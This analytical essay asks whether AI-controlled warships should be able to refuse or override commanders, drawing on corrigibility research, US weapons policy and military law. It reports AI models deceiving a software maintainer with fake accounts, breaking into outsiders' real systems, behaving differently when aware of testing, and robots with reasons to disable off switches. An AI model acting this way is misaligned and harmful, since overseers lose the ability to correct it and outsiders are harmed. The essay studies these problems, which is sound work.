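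The same difference between answers and actions would make an interview with the patrol ship unreliable. Suppose its commander asks whether it would ever warn a foreign navy of an attack, and it says no. It might give that answer every time anyone asks and still send the warning when it has a real order and a radio to use. The question and the crisis are different inputs, and training may have shaped the response to one much more than to the other.

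Political scientists Toni Erskine and Steven Miller argue in *Computer says, "war"* (2026) that language models only appear to deliberate and exercise judgement, when they are really predicting which symbol is likely to come next. They fear that leaders who mistake this for ethical reflection will hand decisions about going to war over to the models. The Mythos findings support their warning about trusting a model's statements, but don't settle whether models lack judgement altogether, since people also condemn things they go on to do. Designers who want to predict a robot's behaviour don't need to answer that question, but they do need to know whether its words are a reliable guide to its conduct, which they were not for Mythos 5.

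Newer Claude models attacked less often in the recreated exercise, but they also mentioned more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they recognized the test. A navy could expect the improvement to last at sea only if it came from training.

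Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outsiders' real systems after testers wrongly told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left the models online. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, but most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do such a thing, so four in 481 million is not a meaningful rate. Navies hold exercises often, and an AI-controlled ship wrongly told that it was in one could fire a real missile while following its orders exactly.

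### From a chat model to a ship at sea

These experiments are better at showing what language models can do than how often they will do it. One model that locks out its users is enough to prove that a language model can intervene against the people it works for, so designers who connect such a model to weapons should expect refusals and plan for interventions. But GPT-6 Astra marked targets in 6% or 92% of trials, depending on the presentation, so a navy could not treat either figure as the true rate for its ship.

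Vals AI also tested commercial models rather than those that companies supply to armed forces, as 24 Канал's *Это доступно каждому* (2026) points out. The same article cites a Congressional Research Service finding that the Pentagon does not yet use leading models directly in autonomous weapons. A military version might have different training, and engineers who have a model's weights can remove much of its tendency to refuse. A patrol ship running such a version may therefore be less reluctant to fire than the original chat model.

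Vals AI considered general-purpose models impractical for aiming drones in real time, because they respond too slowly and need more computing power than a drone can carry. These limits matter less on a warship, which has room for a rack of computers and may have minutes to decide. The models are also improving at physical tasks. Anthropic describes Drone-Bench, a test in which Andon Labs gave 15 models five kinds of drone task. By mid-2026, the best results were close to 100% of the reference score on four of them and about 47% on the fifth.

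A larger gap is in the information the model would receive. In the experiments, a researcher gives it a short text or a set of images in which the wrongdoing is fairly easy to find. The patrol ship's model would receive hours of routine radar reports that other software had already selected and described. If that software labelled the foreign vessel "hostile", the model might never check whether the label was right. Agrawal and colleagues found that busier models reported less misconduct, which hints that a model at sea would intervene less often than one in a test. But their tasks were office work, so applying the finding to a warship is a guess.

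A closer test would give a model a commander, an order to fire first, a radio and a link to other ships' weapons, and then change one thing at a time. Four wordings of the order, three sets of tools, and either a deadline or none would make 24 versions of the crisis. The navy would need 3,000 clean runs of each version to get the one-in-1,000 bound, or 72,000 runs in all.

The navy would have to repeat all of this whenever it updated the model. A ship approved with Claude Opus 4.6 on board would have marked the school in Minab about once in 16 attempts. After an upgrade to Opus 5.5, it would have done so in two out of three attempts.

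## How designers try to limit a robot's power to override commanders

Designers who cannot reliably predict whether a robot will disobey can still limit the effects of its disobedience. They can leave out the equipment it would need to intervene, and they can try to build a program that accepts correction. Both limits have drawbacks. A robot ship without the equipment to warn an enemy may also be unable to hail a fishing boat. If the ship is built to obey every order, it will also carry out criminal ones.

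### Limiting what the robot can reach

The patrol ship can always refuse an order to fire by simply not firing. Its other options depend on what its designers connect to the program that makes its decisions.

| Connection | Override it makes possible | What the navy loses by removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the headquarters above its commander | Appealing over the commander's head | Headquarters hears only the commander's account |
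| Open radio channel | Warning the foreign vessel | The ship cannot hail other vessels or answer distress calls |
| Data link to other ships' weapons | Disabling those weapons | The ships cannot coordinate their defence against missiles |

Designers can also restrict a connection without removing it. They could place simple software between the language model and the radio to block any message that isn't on a fixed list, unless a human operator enters a code. Because this rule concerns only what the software outputs, engineers could prove that it holds whatever the language model does. A one-way link would let the ship receive radar pictures from other ships but not send them commands.

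These limits would work even if the designers were completely wrong about the model's ethics. But they cannot remove every means of intervening, because a patrol ship needs engines and has to send reports. It could steer between the foreign vessel and a crewed ship that is about to shoot, or slant its reports so that no commander would order an attack.

An off switch involves a similar trade-off. A commander ashore would have to send the shutdown command by radio, which an enemy can jam. If designers make the ship hold fire whenever it loses contact, the enemy can disarm it by jamming, but if they let it carry on, its commander cannot call it back. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that some Ukrainian drones can still find and hit their targets if jamming cuts the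 link in the last kilometre. Horowitz expects that effective autonomous weapons generally won't have data links, so they cannot depend on a model that runs in the cloud. A company could cut off a cloud model at its own servers, but it could not do this to the patrol ship, which would carry its model on board.

### What US policy requires

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. Annett and Giordano (2026) go beyond its text in *Losing the Loop* when they describe it as mandating human involvement in every engagement. Horowitz explains that the directive governs how the Pentagon develops and fields these weapons, while separate policies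 and treaty obligations govern the human role in decisions to use force.

The directive has several rules about stopping a weapon:

- The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get more input from an operator.
- Its controls must give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- The department must be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that show unintended behaviour.

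Even so, a person cannot halt every attack once it has begun. The directive uses the term "operator-supervised" for weapons that a person can halt mid-attack, and these are only one class of autonomous weapon. Horowitz notes that operators cannot recall some of the others after launch.

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The patrol ship would probably need their approval, because the exemptions mainly cover defence against attack and non-lethal force. Changing its language model might require a new review, because a substantially different algorithm does. The department must also test for "unanticipated emergent behavior" and show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct it. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

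These rules are mainly meant to reduce "unintended engagements", in which a weapon uses force against something its commander did not mean to attack, rather than failures like the patrol ship's. The directive defines "failure" broadly enough that a refusal to fire might count, but its detailed requirements hardly deal with refusals. A ship that pauses to ask its operator for more input may be doing what the directive requires. The directive also excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it arguably doesn't cover software that disables another ship's weapons over a network.

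The policy may have changed since then. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive so that it adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July, and it is unconfirmed whether the department has issued it. The department must now review the directive every year, its first fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS.

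Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned the 90-day deadline in a letter. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire and warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to trigger incidents. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

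The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and "steerability" as the ability to shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. A ship that refuses an order to fire but lets its commander shut it down is controllable but poorly steered. The memorandum also defines the chain of command as existing "to accomplish a lawful objective". A lawyer could argue that a robot respects such a chain when it refuses an unlawful order, but the memorandum does not authorise a machine to decide what is lawful.

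### The off-switch game

An off switch is of little use if the robot disables it. Even a robot with no fear of death can have a reason to do this, because it cannot achieve most goals while it is off. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) works out when a robot would have a reason to leave the switch alone.

Their game has one human and one robot. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, but is unsure how good a certain action would be for her. It moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

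Suppose the patrol ship is considering an intervention, such as disabling a crewed ship's weapons. It estimates a 60% chance that this would be worth +10 and a 40% chance that it would be worth −10, in arbitrary units. Acting alone is worth

(0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2.

Now suppose the ship asks first, and the human judges rightly with probability *p*, whether the intervention is good or bad. She allows a good intervention with probability *p* and a bad one with probability 1 − *p*. Deferring to her is then worth

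(0.6 × *p* × 10) − (0.4 × (1 − *p*) × 10) = 10*p* − 4.

Deferring is worth more than 2 only if *p* exceeds 0.6. If the human is always right, deferring is worth 6, because she allows every good intervention and blocks every bad one. If her judgment is no better than a coin toss, deferring is worth 1, and the ship does better by acting alone.

We can replace the 60% with any confidence *q* of at least one half. Acting alone is then worth 20*q* − 10 and deferring is worth 10(*p* + *q* − 1), so the ship defers when

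*p* > *q*.

The robot defers only if it rates the human's judgement as more reliable than its own. A ship that is 99% sure of its conclusion will defer only to someone it expects to be right more than 99% of the time. An overconfident robot is therefore hard to control, even if its values are good.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never gains by bypassing a perfectly rational human. If it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, it strictly gains by waiting. They also consider a human who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake, and a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². Its incentive to defer is then

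*σ*² × *s* − |*μ*| × *c*,

where *s* is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and *c* is the chance that she reverses what the robot would otherwise have done. The incentive is stronger when the robot is less certain and when her decisions follow the action's true value more closely. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes the assumption of a bell curve, which its authors considered unrealistic, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

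Designers cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot becomes less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence warrants. The loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, which is very large for a warship.

### A commander the robot distrusts

The robot in the game waits because it can learn from the human's decision. If she switches it off, its planned action was probably bad. This reasoning fails if the patrol ship has concluded that its commander wants to start an unjust war, since she would then forbid an intervention precisely because it would work. If the ship puts her chance of judging correctly at only 0.1, deferring to her is worth −3 while acting alone is still worth 2, so it has no incentive to defer when she would most want it to.

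The proof also assumes that the robot works for the person who can switch it off. A ship designed to protect foreign sailors or uphold international law also has other goals. Even a perfectly rational commander might switch it off for reasons that conflict with those goals, and the theorem doesn't show that the ship would have any reason to let her.

The ship may be wrong about its commander. She may know of an attack that its sensors have not detected, and an enemy could forge messages that make her look like a criminal. The game has no safeguard against such mistakes, because the ship acts on its estimate of *p* whether or not the estimate is correct.

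Designers could have the ship defer to somebody else. If the ship puts the chance that headquarters will judge correctly at 0.9, waiting for headquarters is worth 5, so the ship will not act alone. A navy could appoint an officer outside the local chain of command to answer the ship's requests. But this will not help if the ship is out of contact, if the foreign vessel will be gone in two minutes, or if the ship has concluded that its whole government wants the war.

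When commanders rely heavily on the robot, their judgement also becomes less worth deferring to. Annett and Giordano argue that as AI systems become more autonomous, they filter and rank information before people see it, and people question it less. If all the commander's information about the strait comes from the ship, her decision adds little to what the ship already knows. A patrol aircraft with a human crew would give her independent information, and the ship would have a better reason to wait for her answer.

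In the game, the robot can learn whether its action is good only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, investigate, and only then decide what to do. This possibility matters at sea because the patrol ship can also draw on radar, radio and a library of international law.

### Making a robot indifferent to shutdown

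Corrigibility is a machine's disposition to let its overseers correct it or switch it off. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the problem of giving machines this disposition. They examined a method in which designers adjust a robot's scoring so that it neither gains nor loses when someone switches it off. This method does not require the robot to trust anybody.

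Suppose the ship expects to score 10 if it keeps running and 0 if its commander shuts it down. If its designers add 10 points for a shutdown, the ship has nothing to gain by resisting, even if it thinks its commander is a criminal.

A robot that is indifferent to being switched off has no reason to keep its off switch working. It would not repair a broken switch, and it might disconnect a working one to save a little power. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe such a robot as, at best, indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Soares and colleagues regarded corrigibility as an open problem.

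Both lines of work describe robots that maximise a score. A language model has no score written into it, so designers cannot predict what adding 10 points for a shutdown would do. They must train the model to accept correction and then test whether it does. The mathematics is still a useful warning, because a model that has learned to pursue goals effectively may also have learned to protect its ability to pursue them.

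### Why a mistaken robot disobeys too much

The off-switch game treats the robot's uncertainty as given, whereas Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that has to learn what a person wants from her orders. At each step she gives an order, and the robot either carries it out or does something it expects her to like better. They prove that the ideal robot obeys every order if and only if the person never makes a mistake. If she makes mistakes, a robot must sometimes disobey her to get her a better result than her orders would. They give the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident.

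The proof, which seems to favour disobedient robots, assumes that the robot knows what kinds of thing the person might care about. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which each action had ten features that could matter to the person, and gave some robots the wrong list. Robots whose lists left out features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a robot that obeyed every order blindly. Robots whose lists included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than the blindly obedient one.

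The patrol ship's program might leave out a feature that matters to the commander, such as a promise to an ally. If she orders the ship to escort the ally's tankers through the strait because of that promise, the program might treat the order as a pointless risk and wrongly infer that she is reckless.

Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to detect this. For an initial period, ten orders in their simulations, the robot obeys every order. It also calculates whether it would have obeyed each one on its own judgment, treating that order as the first it had ever received. A robot that uses a certain simple method of estimation should agree with almost any first order, so if it would often have disobeyed, it is probably missing something and should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were.

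A navy could run such a check during routine patrols, but a ship whose choices matched every routine order could still lack the feature that matters in a crisis. Milli and colleagues want robots to eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but they think it crucial that robots err on the side of obedience until then.

### Rare wars and frequent false alarms

A simple calculation also supports obedience. Suppose one order in 1,000 would start an unjust war. The robot recognises 90% of these orders and overrides them, but it also wrongly overrides 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 orders:

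Orders that would start an unjust war: 100, of which it overrides 90

Other orders: 99,900, of which it overrides 999

Share of overrides that are right: 90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%

So about 11 out of 12 overrides are mistakes, even though the robot judges most orders correctly. The same problem affects medical screening for rare diseases, where most positive results can be false even when the test is accurate. The robot would have to cut its false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.09% for half its overrides to be right.

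The result depends heavily on how common the bad orders are:

| Orders that would start an unjust war | Right overrides per 100,000 orders | Wrong overrides per 100,000 orders | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |

Most orders to a warship concern things like course and speed, and a designer could stop the ethical program from reviewing those. Among orders to fire first in peacetime, the share that would start an unjust war might be far higher than one in 1,000. The robot would probably also err more often on these orders, because they are the hardest to judge.

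The 8% figure also doesn't account for how much harm each mistake does. The robot makes about 11 wrong overrides for each right one, so overriding is worthwhile if preventing the war does more than 11 times as much good as the average mistake does harm. If a wrong refusal only causes a ten-minute delay while a second officer confirms the order, 11 of them do little harm compared with a war. A wrong intervention might warn an enemy that really was about to attack, and 11 of those could lose the navy a fleet. The calculation is therefore a strong argument against letting the robot intervene, but a fairly weak one against letting it refuse orders, provided that people can quickly overrule the refusal.

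### What perfect obedience would remove

Perfectly obedient robots would raise no false alarms, but they would also remove a check on criminal orders. Someone who wants to start an illegal war or fire on a crowd has so far needed many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Suppose an attack needs 20 captains and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, compared with zero for 20 perfectly obedient robots. One refusal may not stop the attack, but it can alert others and delay the plan.

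Robots that can refuse orders would not fully restore this check, because identical copies might all obey and a government could retrain them before giving the order. A single rogue commander probably could not retrain them, so their ability to refuse protects better against a rogue commander than against the government that owns the ships.

### Open refusal without sabotage

Anthropic takes a middle position in its constitution, which describes how it wants its Claude models to think and behave. In the version published in January 2026, a model may act as a "conscientious objector" and refuse an instruction it disagrees with, even one from Anthropic. But it should not resist correction by deceiving people, sabotaging work, secretly holding back effort or escaping human control. For now, Anthropic also wants its models to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation.

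Under these rules the patrol ship could refuse to fire and tell its commander so. It could ask for confirmation if it was unsure, but not to stall until the target had gone. It could appeal to headquarters if the navy had approved that channel. It would break the rules if it disabled the crewed ship's weapons or warned the foreign vessel, however good its reasons.

Anthropic's main argument for such limits is that training is imperfect and may give a model mistaken values without anyone noticing, including the model, so people need to be able to correct it. Anthropic's constitution also lists reasons for a model to distrust its own case for drastic action. The model may lack context, it often cannot check what it reads, and someone may be deceiving it to provoke such action. Anthropic also uses the argument about criminal orders. It wants its models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately,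 much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

Anthropic accepts that a model that never sabotages will not do so even when sabotage would be right. In the earlier patrol-ship example, a refusal left 2,752 expected deaths, because the commander could turn to a crewed ship, while disabling that ship's weapons left 1,080. The rule against sabotage would therefore result in 1,672 more expected deaths if the ship's estimates were correct. But if its estimate of the chance of war was far too high, the rule would stop it from needlessly leaving its own side defenceless. The best argument for the rule is that nobody in the strait could easily tell whether the estimates were correct.

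The timing of a refusal matters too. The constitution compares a model to a surgeon, who should decline an operation she has doubts about beforehand rather than stop halfway through. If an uncrewed ship refuses a mission before leaving port, its commander has time to send another ship, but if it refuses after the first missile is launched, it may leave a crewed ship exposed to return fire.

The January constitution covers Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and Anthropic notes that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. A model built for a navy could be one of these, so a military Claude might not follow the same rules. The Pentagon may also want a narrower right to refuse. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous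 Weapons Rules*. That policy could still let a model refuse an illegal order, but the constitution also lets a model refuse a lawful order that it considers unethical. US officials have objected to the constitution itself.

### Whether the training holds in new situations

A rule against sabotage is useful only if the model still follows it in a crisis unlike anything in its training. Evidence on whether models do so is mixed.

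*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) reports encouraging results from older Claude models. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that placed it in fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved a model's results on the test but not in separate audits.

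If a navy's engineers take the obvious approach and train a ship on thousands of simulated standoffs in a strait, it may learn to behave well in simulated standoffs but in few other situations. Teaching it why it should refuse orders openly and never sabotage them might carry over better to other situations.

Jack Lindsey, of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training can carry over, and Lindsey wrote only that it often does so poorly. Neither studied a model in command of weapons.

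The July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute is a reason to take Lindsey's warning seriously. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude is supposed to be honest, yet Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer during a cybersecurity exercise. Whatever the model had learned about honesty did not stop it from deceiving someone while working on a task.

The rule against sabotage would also have to hold under moral prompts, which Agrawal and colleagues found made models more likely to report wrongdoing to outsiders. A navy could test this by training the ship on some kinds of crisis, such as blockades and boarding disputes, and reserving others, such as orders to fire first, for testing. It would need to count refusals and interventions separately, because training that increased both might look successful if it counted only refusals.

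## Whether the law allows the refusal, and who answers for it

Lawyers who write about disobedient robots mostly start from the rules for human soldiers. Soldiers must obey lawful orders, and in Britain one who deliberately disobeys can go to prison for up to ten years. They must also refuse certain orders, and a court can punish them if they obey one.

### Orders that a soldier must refuse

A soldier must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one that is plainly criminal, such as an order to torture a prisoner. A soldier who obeys such an order cannot plead obedience as a defence. According to teaching material from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a soldier who carries out an illegal order is guilty of a war crime if he knew, or reasonably should have known, the circumstances that made it illegal.

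The word "manifestly" protects soldiers, most of whom are not lawyers. *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (Grimal and Pollard, 2021) explains that the law presumes soldiers will recognise only crimes that would be obvious to an ordinary person. Canada tells its forces that such an act "shocks the conscience of every reasonable, right-thinking person".

Countries differ in what else they allow. British and American doctrine mostly requires soldiers to obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. German soldiers may also refuse an order that violates human dignity or is of no use to the service. Australian soldiers should ask for clarification if an order is ambiguous, so a patrol ship that briefly asked its commander to confirm an unclear order to fire would be doing what an Australian sailor should do.

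### Why the duty rarely reaches the decision to go to war

A sailor ordered to fire on a foreign warship in peacetime is not obliged to refuse just because the order could start a war. International law treats starting an illegal war as the crime of aggression, which only leaders can commit. Article 8 bis of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, defines the crime as planning, preparing, initiating or executing an act of aggression by someone in a position "effectively to exercise control over or to direct" a state's political or military action (text reproduced in AJAR's *Crime of aggression*). Ordinary soldiers would never fall under this definition, according to the American Branch of the International Law Association (2011).

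The act must also be a manifest violation of the United Nations Charter by its character, gravity and scale. This covers only the most serious illegal uses of force, as crimeofaggression.info's *Definition of the crime of aggression* explains, and excludes lawful self-defence. Article 8 bis lists an attack on another state's naval forces as an act of aggression, so firing a missile at the foreign vessel could qualify. But a single missile might not be grave enough for anyone to be guilty of the crime. The Advocate, a Canadian legal magazine, concludes that a brief unlawful use of force would not seem to meet the test.

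If a defence minister ordered the shot in the strait as the first move of an invasion, the minister might be guilty of aggression. The commander ashore and a human captain who fired probably would not be. The captain would also not commit a war crime merely because the war was illegal, since a warship is a military target. Grimal and Pollard think that orders to commit crimes against peace would usually count as manifestly unlawful, but they report that US military courts have consistently refused to extend the duty to disobey to the decision to wage war.

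A practical reason for this is that a captain in the strait usually can't judge any better than the patrol ship whether a war would be legal. If he faced prison for guessing wrong, he might hesitate to fight a lawful war.

### Major Pfaff and Lieutenant Watada

A soldier can sometimes refuse to help with a war without having a duty to refuse. Florian Pfaff, a major in the German armed forces, was working on a military software project when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003. He feared that the software could support the war, which he considered illegal. In April he refused orders twice, citing his conscience, according to Narr's *Von der Pflicht zum Frieden* (2006). But *HU macht Radio*, from the German civil-liberties group Humanistische Union, dates his refusal to 20 March. It also reports that a week of psychiatric examination found nothing wrong with him, and that his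 superiors then ordered him to stop checking whether he was taking part in a crime.

A military court demoted Pfaff to captain. He appealed, and so did the armed forces' attorney, who wanted him expelled. On 21 June 2005 the Federal Administrative Court acquitted him. Germany's constitution makes freedom of conscience inviolable, and the court held that this right "cannot be superseded by an order", as quoted in DW's *Court Backs Soldier's Anti-Iraq War Stance* (2005).

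The court did not have to decide whether Pfaff was right about the war. Schultz, in *Was the War on Iraq Illegal?*, explains that a decision of conscience must be serious, deep and absolutely binding on the person who makes it, but judges do not ask whether it is correct. The court discussed the war at length and had "grave concerns" about its legality, though Schultz points out that these remarks were not a binding part of the ruling. According to the Humanistische Union's *Ein Ministerium windet sich*, Germany's defence ministry replied that no competent international body had found the war illegal, and issued guidance meant to minimize the effect of such refusals on military readiness.

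First Lieutenant Ehren Watada, an American officer, raised much the same objection and lost. He refused to deploy to Iraq in 2006 because he believed the war was illegal, but the court would not let him argue this because it considered sending soldiers abroad a political question. According to Grimal and Pollard, he eventually left the army with the worst administrative discharge an officer can receive.

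Neither case gives much support to a robot's refusal. Pfaff won because forcing him to act against his conscience would have wronged him, and the army could give his work to someone else. Nobody has shown that the patrol ship has a conscience that an order could violate. The German court left out whether Pfaff's judgement was correct, but people do care about this with a machine, because a navy has no reason to tolerate a ship whose judgement is wrong, even if it is sincere.

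### A staged test for robots

Grimal and Pollard want machines to take over part of the duty to disobey. Human soldiers have many reasons to obey a bad order, including fear of a court martial and of looking like a coward, and a machine has none of these. They argue that of three common reasons for refusing orders, only preventing a wrong applies to a machine, while following one's conscience and avoiding harm to oneself do not.

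Their "robot rules of engagement" check each order in stages:

1. The machine checks that the order is authentic.
2. It applies the main laws on conduct in war. It asks whether the target is military, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and whether the attackers have taken all practicable precautions.
3. It compares the order with other treaties, customary law and the state's own manuals and rules of engagement. It also looks for signs that whoever gave the order is acting out of revenge or self-preservation.
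4. If the order fails a check, the machine refuses it. If the order passes, the machine lets it through and may keep checking while others carry it out.

A refusal can take three forms. In a passive refusal, the machine reports the problem and lets the commander give a similar order again. In an active refusal, it rejects the order but still accepts similar ones later. In a preventative refusal, it also puts safeguards in place so that nobody can issue a similar order. Preventative refusal is an intervention, because the machine stops other people from giving such orders.

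Grimal and Pollard compare the system to the anti-stall mechanism in an aircraft, which corrects a pilot's error. They suggest that the system might have stopped the USS Vincennes from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988 by detecting the airliner's signal. The comparison also weakens their case, as they acknowledge in a footnote, because a faulty anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's whole 737 Max fleet in 2019.

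The order to the patrol ship passes the first stage because it is authentic, and the second because the foreign vessel is a warship with no civilians nearby. At the third stage, the ship's peacetime rules of engagement would probably allow it to fire only in self-defence, so it would refuse the order.

A government that wanted the ship to fire could change those rules the same day. But the third stage also covers treaties, and Grimal and Pollard insist that a state cannot use its own manuals to weaken its treaty obligations. The UN Charter forbids force against another state unless the Security Council authorises it or the state is defending itself against an armed attack. By their reasoning, the ship should still refuse unless one of these exceptions applies.

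They apply only the laws on conduct in war, even in their most extreme example, a machine that examines an order to launch nuclear weapons. They leave the laws on starting wars to a separate article. They also recommend passive refusal for this machine, as "a word of caution", so that people still decide.

The ship's decision would still be hard if the Charter were added to the test. Some governments claim a right to strike before an attack arrives. The German court mentioned a formula from 1842 that allows this only when the need is "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means". To apply it, the ship would have to know whether the foreign vessel was about to shoot.

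### What a refusal means for the people involved

A court cannot try a ship for disobedience, so the legal question is what the refusal means for the people and the state behind it. A state almost never breaks international law when its ship holds fire, even if the shot would have been legal. As Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) point out in *Programmed to Obey*, the laws of war permit force against legitimate targets but do not require it.

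An intervention has no such protection. A sailor who disabled his own side's weapons or warned a foreign navy could face charges as serious as mutiny or aiding the enemy. The duty to refuse an unlawful order would be a poor defence, because it only requires him not to carry out the order himself.

Walker-Munro (2023) argues in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* that the duty also stays with people when machines are involved. Soldiers who act on a machine's advice must be able to take reasonable steps to check it, for example against satellite pictures or reports from people on the ground. Walker-Munro adds that they should never leave a decision to the machine alone, and that its past reliability is no guarantee. How much checking is enough remains unsettled. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, published Australian doctrine does not yet set a standard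 for commanders who order strikes on an AI's recommendation.

Walker-Munro is mainly concerned with machines that recommend an attack, but a machine that objects to one also affects people's legal position. Under Australian law, a soldier who obeys an unlawful order has a defence if he did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that it was unlawful. Suppose the patrol ship refuses to fire and reports that the foreign vessel has stopped its engines and is pulling fishermen out of the water. The commander then orders a crewed ship to fire. If its captain has read the report and fires without checking, he will find it hard to argue later that he could not reasonably have known the order was unlawful.

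A refusal without reasons would put the captain on notice of much less. In the earlier calculation, where one order in 1,000 would start an unjust war, about 11 in 12 of the robot's overrides were mistakes. A captain who knew that would have little reason to doubt his orders just because the robot refused them. So the robot's reasons matter legally as well as its refusal, if they are facts people can check.

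### Being stopped from breaking the law

Arthur Holland Michel objects to the refusals themselves in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* (2026). He argues that preventing a person from violating the law is not the same as enabling her to comply with it, because complying means choosing to follow the law when one could have broken it. If a machine blocks the unlawful choice, the person has neither followed the law nor broken it, but has done "some third thing". Holland Michel thinks this makes it harder to meet the standards for using autonomous weapons lawfully, and that the problem grows as designers tie refusals more closely to the law.

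Holland Michel is right about the word "comply". If a bystander knocks the gun out of a man's hand, we wouldn't say the man has obeyed the law against murder, though we'd still want the bystander to step in. The officer's order might have killed the children in the house, so they have an enormous interest in the robot's refusal and hardly any in whether she exercises her legal agency. The laws of war exist largely to protect people like them, so an argument based only on the officer's agency leaves out most of the law's purpose.

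The officer still has some agency, because she decided to attack before the robot refused, and people can judge her for that decision. Many legal systems punish attempted crimes for the same reason.

A better version of the worry is about the victims, who could be worse off if officers rely on the robot and become less careful. Suppose an officer considers 100 unlawful strikes. If she is careful, she rejects 90 and orders the other ten. A robot that refuses 80% of unlawful orders stops eight of those, so two go ahead. But if she comes to rely on the robot and rejects only 50, it stops 40 of the remaining 50 and ten go ahead, as many as if she had been careful and had no robot. If she became any less careful than that, having the robot would lead to more deaths.

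Holland Michel's argument supports keeping officers responsible for their own checks, but it gives little reason to build a weapon that cannot refuse.

Shany and Shereshevsky also value human choice, but they worry about a machine that obeys the law too exactly. Soldiers sometimes spare an enemy they may lawfully kill. An autonomous weapon might use force whenever the law permits it, and they think this would make war less humane even if the weapon never broke a rule. Grimal and Pollard's machine would not fully answer this objection. It can hold back when national policy is stricter than the law, but it has no stage for sparing an enemy out of mercy.

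### Who can fairly be blamed

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow makes the best-known argument that nobody may be to blame for what an autonomous weapon does. He imagines a robotic aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does this for a reason, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime.

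Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- **The programmers.** They are at fault if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the machine might attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle anyway takes on that risk. And if the machine learns from experience, it may make choices that they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
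- **The commanding officer.** An officer who orders an artillery barrage answers for the shells that go astray. Sparrow accepts that the same could apply to a weapon that is merely unpredictable. He thinks it becomes unfair once the machine is really choosing its own targets, because the officer did not control the choice.
- **The machine.** To hold it responsible, people would have to be able to punish it, and punishment requires that it can suffer in a way that moves us. If a victim's relative asked whether the robot had suffered enough, it would be no answer to say that it had been unable to play chess online.

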